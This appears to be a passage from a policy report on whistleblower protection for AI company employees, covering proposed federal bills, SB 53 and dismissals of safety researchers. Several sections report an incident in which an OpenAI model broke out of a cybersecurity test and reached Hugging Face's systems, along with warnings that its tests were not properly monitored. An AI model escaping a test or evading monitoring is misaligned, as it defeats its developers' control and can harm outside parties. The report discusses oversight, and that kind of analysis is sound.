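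They somewhat overstate the burden, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the wording also creates a timing problem. Suppose the evaluator emails her manager on the day she runs her simulation, and he fires her the next morning. The company could argue that she had reported a danger but not yet a failure to respond to it. A court might answer that firing her was not an appropriate response, but she could not count on that when she wrote the email.

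Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the bill with an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They imagine an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told the government. The bill would probably protect her if OpenAI had ignored the problem. If OpenAI's engineers were already working on a fix, she would need reason to think it was too slow or too weak.

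A warning about a more distant danger would be harder to protect. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to exclude highly speculative future harms, much as the law for federal employees does.

### Who could report, and to whom

The new bill would protect current and former employees, whatever their job, as well as independent contractors. An engineer would not have to work out whether she was "responsible for" risk, as she does under SB 53. Her employer could be any business that pays her for her work. This would avoid the early problem with private subsidiaries under Sarbanes-Oxley, which Grassley complained about in 2010. OpenAI's staff would have the same protection as employees of listed companies.

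The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to her supervisor, or to anyone else at her employer whom she reasonably believes can deal with the problem, but not reports to the press. It would protect testimony only in court cases and in investigations by Congress, the Justice Department or an appropriate agency. The bill does not mention presidential commissions, so an employee who testified before one, as Roger Boisjoly did, would face some of the same uncertainty as under the current law for contractors.

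The biologist from an outside testing firm would gain some protection. Her firm could not lawfully fire her for telling the Attorney General that a developer had ignored her warning about a dangerous virus. But the developer is not her employer, so it could still end the firm's contract or cut off her access to the model. Her warning to the developer would not count as a protected report, because internal reports must go to someone who works for her own employer. Although only the developer can fix the model, she would have to tell her own supervisor or the government to be sure of protection.

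Many testers are not paid by developers. Gitau and colleagues note that some evaluation organisations work through unpaid partnerships, and Sayidali and colleagues also mention academics and volunteers who try to break a model's safeguards. A developer can use its terms of service to cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Their precedents include the law for federal contractors' employees and *Lawson v. FMR*, in which the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to the staff of a public company's contractors.

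### Complaints and remedies

Most of the bill's enforcement provisions have a close counterpart in older law.

| Provision | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Reports of a substantial and specific danger | The law for federal employees |
| Reports inside the company | Sarbanes-Oxley, and the nuclear law since 1992 |
| Contributing-factor test and early screening of weak complaints | The 1992 nuclear amendments, through the 2000 aviation law |
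| Federal court if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Double back pay and up to six years to sue | Dodd-Frank |
| Jury trial; no waivers or forced arbitration | Sarbanes-Oxley, as Dodd-Frank amended it |

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith.

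The six-year limit applies only to the lawsuit. The bill sets no separate deadline for the complaint to the Labor Department, but it borrows the aviation law's procedure, which gives workers 90 days. A court could therefore hold that an engineer who waited four months to file a complaint had lost her claim, even though the six years had not passed. Congress could avoid this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill, as it did when it later amended Sarbanes-Oxley.

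An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes equity. If an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, is out of work for two years, double back pay would be about $2.2 million with equity and $1.1 million without. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. That decision makes it risky to rely on Lawrence Lessig's view that California protects vested options as wages. Congress could settle the question by stating in the bill whether lost pay includes equity.

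Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to protect an employee's job before her case ends, as they can under SB 53. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department must already order reinstatement if its investigators find reasonable cause to believe the complaint, and the employer's objection does not suspend the order. But investigators rule for workers in only about 1 percent of whistleblower cases, so an early hearing before a judge could still help.

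### What supporters would add

Under the bill, no contract could waive an employee's rights or force her into arbitration before she sought relief. A company could still ask her to sign a broad secrecy agreement, as long as it did not enforce the agreement against a protected report. Because such agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, Sayidali and colleagues want to ban the agreements themselves, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

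Another gap is that the bill protects reports of breaches of federal law but not of state law, and most American rules written for frontier developers come from the states. If the marketing employee discovers that her company has lied about weapons risks, California's general statute protects her because the lie breaches SB 53. For the federal bill to protect her, she would have to argue that the company had also broken a federal law, such as one on securities fraud, or had failed to respond to a danger. Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws and name state regulators as recipients.

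Princeton CITP would go further and protect reports that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. It cites OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. The added protection would help employees in states that do not require a company to follow its own safety plan.

Gitau and colleagues propose several other changes:

- A company that punishes an employee within 90 days of her report would have to rebut a presumption of retaliation. California already has such a rule. It would have helped Maria, the railway inspector fired two weeks after her report.
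- An employee could lawfully refuse an order that she reasonably believes would break federal law or a state AI law. Nuclear workers have had a similar right since 1992.
- A worker whose visa is at risk because of retaliation could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending.
- An employee could go to the public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

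Gitau and colleagues also want penalties for companies and managers. The bill would make a company compensate the employee but would not fine the company, whereas the NRC can fine nuclear companies for retaliation. A $600,000 payment would be 0.01 percent of the $6 billion that Gitau and colleagues say an AI company might spend on stock compensation in a year. They propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who deliberately retaliated could face up to a year in prison, or five years if the employee had reported a danger to the public.

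The bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. Congress typically provides rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, according to Princeton CITP. Someone who exposed a fraud at an AI company could still seek a reward from the SEC.

### Objections

By mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial opposition from the industry. They noted that some commentators who usually resist AI regulation, including the venture investor Martin Casado, had reacted favourably to California's whistleblower proposal. They attributed this partly to the low burden of compliance, since a company only has to refrain from retaliating and does not have to test or delay anything.

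Employers could still object to the bill's breadth. Its literal wording covers any federal offence committed while a company develops AI, which might include underpaying its AI developers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 53's danger standard was too subjective, and that complaint applies more strongly to this bill, which has no casualty threshold. But the bill, like SB 53, protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, which limits the harm from a mistaken warning.

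Some of the supporters' additions would be harder to pass. Fines based on worldwide revenue would give companies a financial reason to oppose the bill, and protection for public disclosures would revive the dispute over trade secrets that followed the 2024 letter.

### The defence bill amendment

The bill has made little progress as a separate measure. The Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on 15 May 2025. A year later, the legislation-tracking website Bill Sponsor listed no further action. Bill Cassidy, not Grassley, chairs the committee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

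In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed what Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical protections as Senate Amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorisation bill. Members often attach other proposals to that bill because Congress treats it as essential. The fiscal 2013 version created the law that protects federal contractors' employees from retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues credit the new amendment with covering contractors as well as employees, but Grassley's original bill already covered both.

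The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's version received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Senators cannot amend a bill on the floor until they take it up. In September POGO, a government watchdog group, reported that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the committee's text. That was still the Senate's only text in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the House's bill.

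The amendment had therefore missed its best chance of a vote. Unless the Senate takes up the bill after all, the protections can become law this way only if the negotiators write them into the final version. Time is also short for Grassley's separate bill, which will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### The Great American AI Act and SB 53

Obernolte also wrote a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would set federal rules for frontier developers and stop states from enforcing many of their own. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the draft's release in June and one safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

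Its whistleblower section looks narrower than the bill Obernolte sponsored in 2025. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the section protects employees and independent contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", but the summary does not mention reports of danger. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay.

The draft would at least create more violations to report. It would make SB 53's main duties on safety frameworks and incident reports federal, and require large developers to undergo outside audits. Fines could reach $1 million a day. A tester whose company skipped a promised test would have a federal violation to report, but the evaluator at the chemical plant would not if the company had kept all its promises, even if the model was still dangerous.

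For three years, the draft would block, or pre-empt, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would leave in place general laws and laws on how people use AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, with state attorneys general sharing enforcement. It also says that general labour and workplace protections would survive.

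California's Section 1102.5 should survive because it applies to all employers, and it would protect employees who reported breaches of the new federal duties. Section 1107.1, which covers catastrophic risks, is less certain to survive because it applies only to frontier developers. California could defend it as a workplace protection, but it is part of SB 53, and Trahan's office lists whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. If courts held that the federal law displaced Section 1107.1, covered employees would lose, for three years, their right to report dangers that break no law. They could also lose SB 53's anonymous channel and monthly updates, and the official summary gives no equivalent for either.

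New York and Illinois protect employees who report dangers that break no law. These protections come from general employment statutes, which the draft would probably leave in force. An engineer in New York could then be protected for reporting a dangerous but lawful model, while a colleague in San Francisco would not be. Congress could avoid this difference by exempting state whistleblower laws from pre-emption or by adopting the danger standard from Grassley's bill. That bill contains no pre-emption clause, so it could operate alongside SB 53.

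Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, argues that a federal AI framework must replace state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This is a stronger argument for pre-empting safety standards than whistleblower protections. A company may need different documents to satisfy three states' reporting rules, but it can comply with all three states' bans on retaliation by not retaliating.

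### The Senate talks and the December bills

In the autumn, senators including Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were trying to agree on a separate bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

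The talks had stalled by 29 September without producing a bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), so it is unclear what the senators would do for whistleblowers. A duty of care could help employees even without a special clause on danger, because failing to take reasonable precautions might itself break federal law. The grid engineer could then report a violation under section 1102.5. But if the final bill overrode SB 53 and included neither a clear duty nor an anti-retaliation provision, she would have less protection than she has now.

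The groups lobbying the senators treated whistleblower protection as a secondary demand. In a letter published by the campaign group ARI (2026), dozens of organisations asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and continued power for states to go further. They listed whistleblower protections among several other measures that deserved attention, but not as part of the minimum they expected from a federal law.

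By December, some members of Congress had moved away from pre-emption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Schiff's bill would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which would give the regulator a power like the one the NRC used at Millstone. Trahan's earlier draft with Obernolte would have suspended much of SB 53 for three years, but her revised bill would leave SB 53's stronger protections in force.

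## What has happened to AI employees who spoke up?

Since 2024, several employees of AI companies have lost their jobs after raising safety concerns. When the companies explained the dismissals, they gave reasons other than those concerns. Other employees resigned publicly, or objected and kept working.

How much the law could help these employees depends largely on whom they told. A report to a manager can qualify for protection under section 1102.5, SB 53 and Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. None of the three protects a disclosure to the public or, in most circumstances, to an outside safety researcher.

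### Objections inside the company

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, and twenty House Democrats then described it in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

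On the same day, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees' warning, although it is easier to build a monitor to catch an attack that has already happened.

If OpenAI had fired either employee for the warning, Grassley's bill would have given them the strongest claim. The bill would have covered a warning made to executives, and the executives' answer would have helped show that the company had failed to respond to a danger. SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause would have been harder to use. A model that escapes from a test meets the clause's requirement of evading its developer's control, but the employees would also have needed to foresee harm above the clause's threshold. If OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its published safety framework, the employees could have reported a violation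 instead.

OpenAI's leaders had also overruled employees' concerns about the schedule when they released GPT-4 Omni in May 2024. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that the company "didn’t cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In early 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

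Even if her objection was the real reason, she might have no whistleblower claim. Erotica is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had said that the product would break a law, such as one on sexual material and children, and had reasonable cause to believe it.

Grassley's bill might cover her if she had warned of a specific danger to users' health. Gantt gives the example of an employee who reveals that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks this would probably fall short of a catastrophic risk but would be a substantial and specific danger to public health. An objection based on taste or company values would not qualify.

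The contributing-factor test would help her only if her objection was protected. If it was, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her over the discrimination complaint anyway.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and rose to a leadership position within months. According to his lawsuit, he tried to put safeguards on the development of the chatbot Grok, but his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, refused. Kim says that Elon Musk had expected the company to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. He says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

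Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned share offering. He accuses them of retaliation and wrongful discharge in violation of California law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which reported the suit. Kim was by then president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

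SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause cannot help Kim because it took effect in January 2026, at least three months after he lost his job. The 1986 law for defence contractors similarly came too late to help Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald.

Employees in California usually bring retaliation claims like Kim's under section 1102.5, and wrongful discharge claims under the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Kim would easily meet two of section 1102.5's requirements, since he was an employee and complained to his supervisor.

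He will have a harder time showing that he reported a violation of law. He says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. This connects his safety concerns to lawbreaking, but xAI could reply that he was predicting violations, not reporting any. He would have a stronger case if he had told Ba that Grok was already breaking a particular law. The complaints about bias that Law360 describes might be easier to present as reports of an existing violation.

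Kim has better evidence of causation. California's presumption of retaliation would apply if xAI dismissed him within 90 days of a protected complaint, and the contributing-factor test would also help him. Being dismissed just before a safety presentation looks suspicious, but xAI has not yet given its account, and a company can have other reasons for removing a manager.

Grassley's bill would not require the employee to identify a broken law. He says Ba rejected his proposals, which would help him show that xAI had failed to respond. But he would still have to point to a specific danger, and a general complaint that the company gave safety too little priority might be too vague.

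### Sharing material with outside researchers

OpenAI has twice fired safety researchers after disputes about what they shared with people outside the company. The first case, in April 2024, was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the company's team for controlling AI systems more capable than humans.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's defences against foreign theft of its models and technical secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to board members. He said the human resources department warned him, and that the company later told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because of the memo. The company accused him of leaking a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed sensitive information first. OpenAI said that the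 concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner objected internally in his memo to the board, but he shared the other document with outsiders. He would struggle to get protection for either under today's California law. The memo described weak security rather than a breach of law. To use SB 53, he would have to show that his job included managing the risk of critical safety incidents and that he reasonably expected a theft to lead to a catastrophe.

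Grassley's bill would fit the memo much better, because it covers security lapses. Board members would probably count as recipients, since they could order the company to fix its security. The bill would not protect his disclosure to the three researchers. But if OpenAI told him what he says it told him, that would be strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. The company would also find it hard to prove that it would have fired him over the other document alone.

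The second dispute began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to ensure that advanced AI models can still be monitored. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three said in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

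OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. Once the messages are gone, it is harder for either side to prove what they contained.

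The three published their letter on 8 October. They alleged that OpenAI's reasons were pretexts and that it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

OpenAI answered the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also responded in an internal memo.

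The researchers communicated with several different people, and the law treats each communication differently.

| Communication | Could it support a retaliation claim? |
|---|---|
| Warnings to OpenAI managers before the dismissals | Yes, under all three laws, if the subject qualifies |
| Korbak's conversations with METR | Probably not under California law; arguable under Grassley's bill |
| Signal chats with Greenblatt | No, because he was neither an official nor a colleague |
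| The letter of 8 October | Not over the dismissals, because OpenAI had already made them |

Under the federal bill, Korbak could argue that METR was working for his employer when it investigated the break-in at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could reply that METR was working independently. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 leave less room for Korbak's argument, because an internal report must go to someone with authority over the worker or to a fellow employee.

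Korbak's statement that he was doing his job recalls the case of Robert Mackowiak, a nuclear inspector whom a court protected in 1984 for reporting faults as his job required. But Mackowiak had complained to his employer and the NRC. A law protecting people whose job is to report danger would not help Korbak unless it also covered reports to METR.

The researchers' best claim would therefore rest on what they had told their managers. They would probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since they belonged to the safety team and Forlini links them to the Hugging Face investigation. They would still need to point to a warning they had given about a catastrophic risk or a breach of law, and a disagreement about research priorities would not be enough.

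If such a warning contributed to the dismissals, the outcome could depend on how OpenAI had treated employees who broke the same rules but had not criticised its safety work.

A group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and no lawsuit by the researchers is publicly known.

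Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals show AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR did publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in August, but it could investigate only because OpenAI had invited it.

### Resigning in public

Other employees have explained their reasons after leaving. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who had publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within a week. One researcher left OpenAI because she feared that its advertising plans for ChatGPT could lead to users being manipulated.

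Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to win the race because no competitor would be as responsible. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

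Coxon left Anthropic with no equity because he had worked there for four months and employees' shares only begin to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop*. He still has equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised both companies.

Daniel Kokotajlo had risked losing shares he had already earned because he would not sign a contract. Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned when he left Anthropic. The company did not dismiss him, so he has no dismissal to challenge under any of the three laws. An anti-retaliation provision also cannot compensate someone for what they lose by resigning on principle.

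His warning would also be difficult to turn into a protected disclosure. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that pressure to race could lead the company to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight in the future. This prediction may be sound, but it identifies no violation or specific danger, so his post gave a regulator little to investigate despite its more than 115 million views.

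Two colleagues publicly agreed with him while they still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" about the belief that AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI models, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He said he was speaking for himself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

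Hubinger and Marks still had jobs to lose, so they took a legal risk that Coxon avoided. None of the three laws protects a post on social media, so they had to rely on Anthropic's tolerance. Employees are somewhat safer when they speak up together. In July more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A company could hardly dismiss every employee who signed, though it could still single out a few.

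### Reports to the government

The whistleblowers behind the 2024 SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts are still anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they faced retaliation. None of the named employees who lost their jobs is known to have gone to a government agency first, so their cases are weak evidence of how companies treat people who use the outside channels that the law protects most clearly.

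By early October 2026 Coxon had repeated his warning in testimony, and CBS News had called him a whistleblower in a video about it. Grassley's bill could help a former employee if a company later blacklisted or otherwise punished him for testifying to Congress, but it would not restore the shares Coxon gave up when he resigned.

### Company policies and employees' trust

Companies' own policies mainly cover reports inside the company. In 2024 senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did the same (Senator Schatz's office's *Letter to OpenAI*). That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation.

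The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published plan for managing dangerous models, made similar promises. Employees could anonymously report possible breaches of the plan to the officer in charge of it. Anthropic said it would protect them from retaliation and let reports about that officer's conduct go to the board.

Promises like these do not settle a dispute about what an employee may tell outsiders. A company can forbid retaliation and also have strict rules on sensitive information, and both may apply to a conversation with an outside safety researcher. Korbak's case suggests that a company hiring an outside investigator could simply tell its staff in writing what they may share, through which channels, and whom to ask if unsure. Employees could then follow the rules with more confidence, and the company would find it harder to invent a breach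 afterwards.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI employees know about their companies' reporting channels or trust them. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. But such worry doesn't show whether employees know where to report a concern or trust their managers to listen.

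The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said they feared that the company's communications about their case had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. They have an interest in saying so, but their fear is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals. Employees who don't know exactly which rule the three were dismissed for breaking may decide that it is safer not to talk to outsiders or disagree with managers.

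SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but not to find out whether their employees would use it. A regulator could find out by having someone survey the staff, as the NRC did at Millstone.

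## Can insiders substitute for independent inspectors?

Whistleblower laws mainly help employees reveal a danger to someone who is not responsible for it. But employees can report only what they have noticed, even if they trust their company's reporting channel, and after a report someone still has to verify that the danger is real and force the company to correct it.

Many industries also rely on independent inspectors, such as government officials or outside auditors, who have a right to examine a company's work.

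| Step | What an insider can do | What an inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the work every day, but may get used to a fault | Sees only a sample, but can compare companies |
| Reveal | May fear for her job or be bound by secrecy | Has a duty to report, but may depend on the company's goodwill or fees |
| Verify | Can supply evidence, but cannot make colleagues hand over theirs | Can demand records and repeat tests, given legal access and enough expertise |
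| Force a correction | Can usually only persuade | An official may be able to fine or close the company; a private auditor can only report |

### Dangers that both missed

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had NRC inspectors on site and employees protected by section 211, but acid still ate a football-sized hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel before anyone recognised the danger. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years. When workers found the hole in March 2002, the acid had eaten away more than six inches of steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure water.

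Rust and boric acid had repeatedly clogged filters inside the reactor building, and in 2000 staff photographed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. The NRC's inspectors knew that boric acid was leaking, but the GAO concluded in 2004 that they had not recognised how serious the leak was. Engineers and regulators expected acid on such a hot surface to dry into fairly harmless crystals.

The useful clue came from the Oconee station in South Carolina, where workers found dangerous cracks in the same kind of nozzle in early 2001. That August, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check theirs. A regulator can connect problems at different plants because it sees all of them, while an engineer usually sees only her own plant.

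NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC a misleading account of its earlier inspections of the lid, and juries later convicted two former employees of deceiving the agency. Workers discovered the hole when a nozzle they were repairing shifted.

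Stronger whistleblower protection would probably have made little difference. An engineer who thought the deposits were harmless had nothing to report, and the inspectors who should have questioned that view shared it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, let selected Boeing employees act as its inspectors and approve much of the company's work. These employees knew the aircraft well, and the FAA did not have enough staff to check everything itself. But Boeing paid them, and their managers wanted to deliver the new 737 MAX on time.

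Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

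Some employees did object inside the company. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and about 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

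The FAA had a chance to force a correction after the first crash. Its staff estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

In December 2020 Congress strengthened both kinds of oversight. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine a company that interferes with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Congress also extended the 2000 aviation law's anti-retaliation provision, written for airlines and their contractors, to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Even so, an expert panel created under the new law found in February 2024 that Boeing employees doubted that the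 company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

### Tips and outside tests

Theranos claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. A state inspector visited its California laboratory in late 2013 and found only minor problems. According to *Bad Blood*, by the journalist John Carreyrou, the company did not show the inspector the room that held its own testing devices.

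Two young Theranos employees knew what was happening at the company. Tyler Shultz wrote to New York officials under a false name in 2014 and then complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Erika Cheung saw the devices fail quality checks and told her managers. Both resigned, and the company's lawyers later threatened them with legal action. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within days and found that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July 2016 the agency moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate.

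Cheung told the inspectors what the first visit had missed. But she could not have demanded records from the laboratory or closed it herself, and without an agency that understood blood tests, her letter might have achieved as little as her complaints to her managers.

Volkswagen's engineers kept their secret from regulators for much longer. The company designed software that detected when a diesel car was being tested in a laboratory and only then turned the emissions controls fully on. Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017 that some engineers had objected to the software in 2006, and that a supervisor had decided to go ahead and told them not to get caught.

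Official laboratory tests could not expose the cheating because the software was built to pass them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road instead. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California and federal regulators ran more tests, pressed Volkswagen to explain the results, and threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told California officials about the software. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating the next month.

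The employee's information mattered because the road tests showed that the cars' emissions were high without showing why. But he spoke only when regulators already had strong evidence and could keep new cars off the market.

### The chance that someone speaks up

Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software, yet none of them went to a regulator sooner. An example with invented numbers helps explain why.

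Suppose five employees know about a danger, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance of at least one report is 41 percent. If a stronger law raised each person's chance to 25 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 76 percent.

But colleagues do not decide independently, because they have the same managers and have heard the same stories about what happens to people who complain. If all five act exactly alike, the chance of a report falls back to 10 percent, as if only one of them knew.

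Real workplaces probably lie in between. Suppose that half the time the company has just punished someone and everybody keeps quiet, while the other half each employee has a 20 percent chance of reporting. Each employee reports 10 percent of the time on average, but the chance of at least one report is 34 percent instead of 41 percent. If nobody has noticed the danger, the chance is zero however good the law is.

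Now add an inspector who finds a fifth of such dangers without any help from employees.

| Situation | Chance that someone reveals the danger | With the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Five people know; each has a 25% chance, independently | 76% | 81% |
| Five people know; each has a 10% chance, independently | 41% | 53% |
| Five people know; each has a 10% chance, and all act alike | 10% | 28% |
| Nobody has noticed | 0% | 20% |

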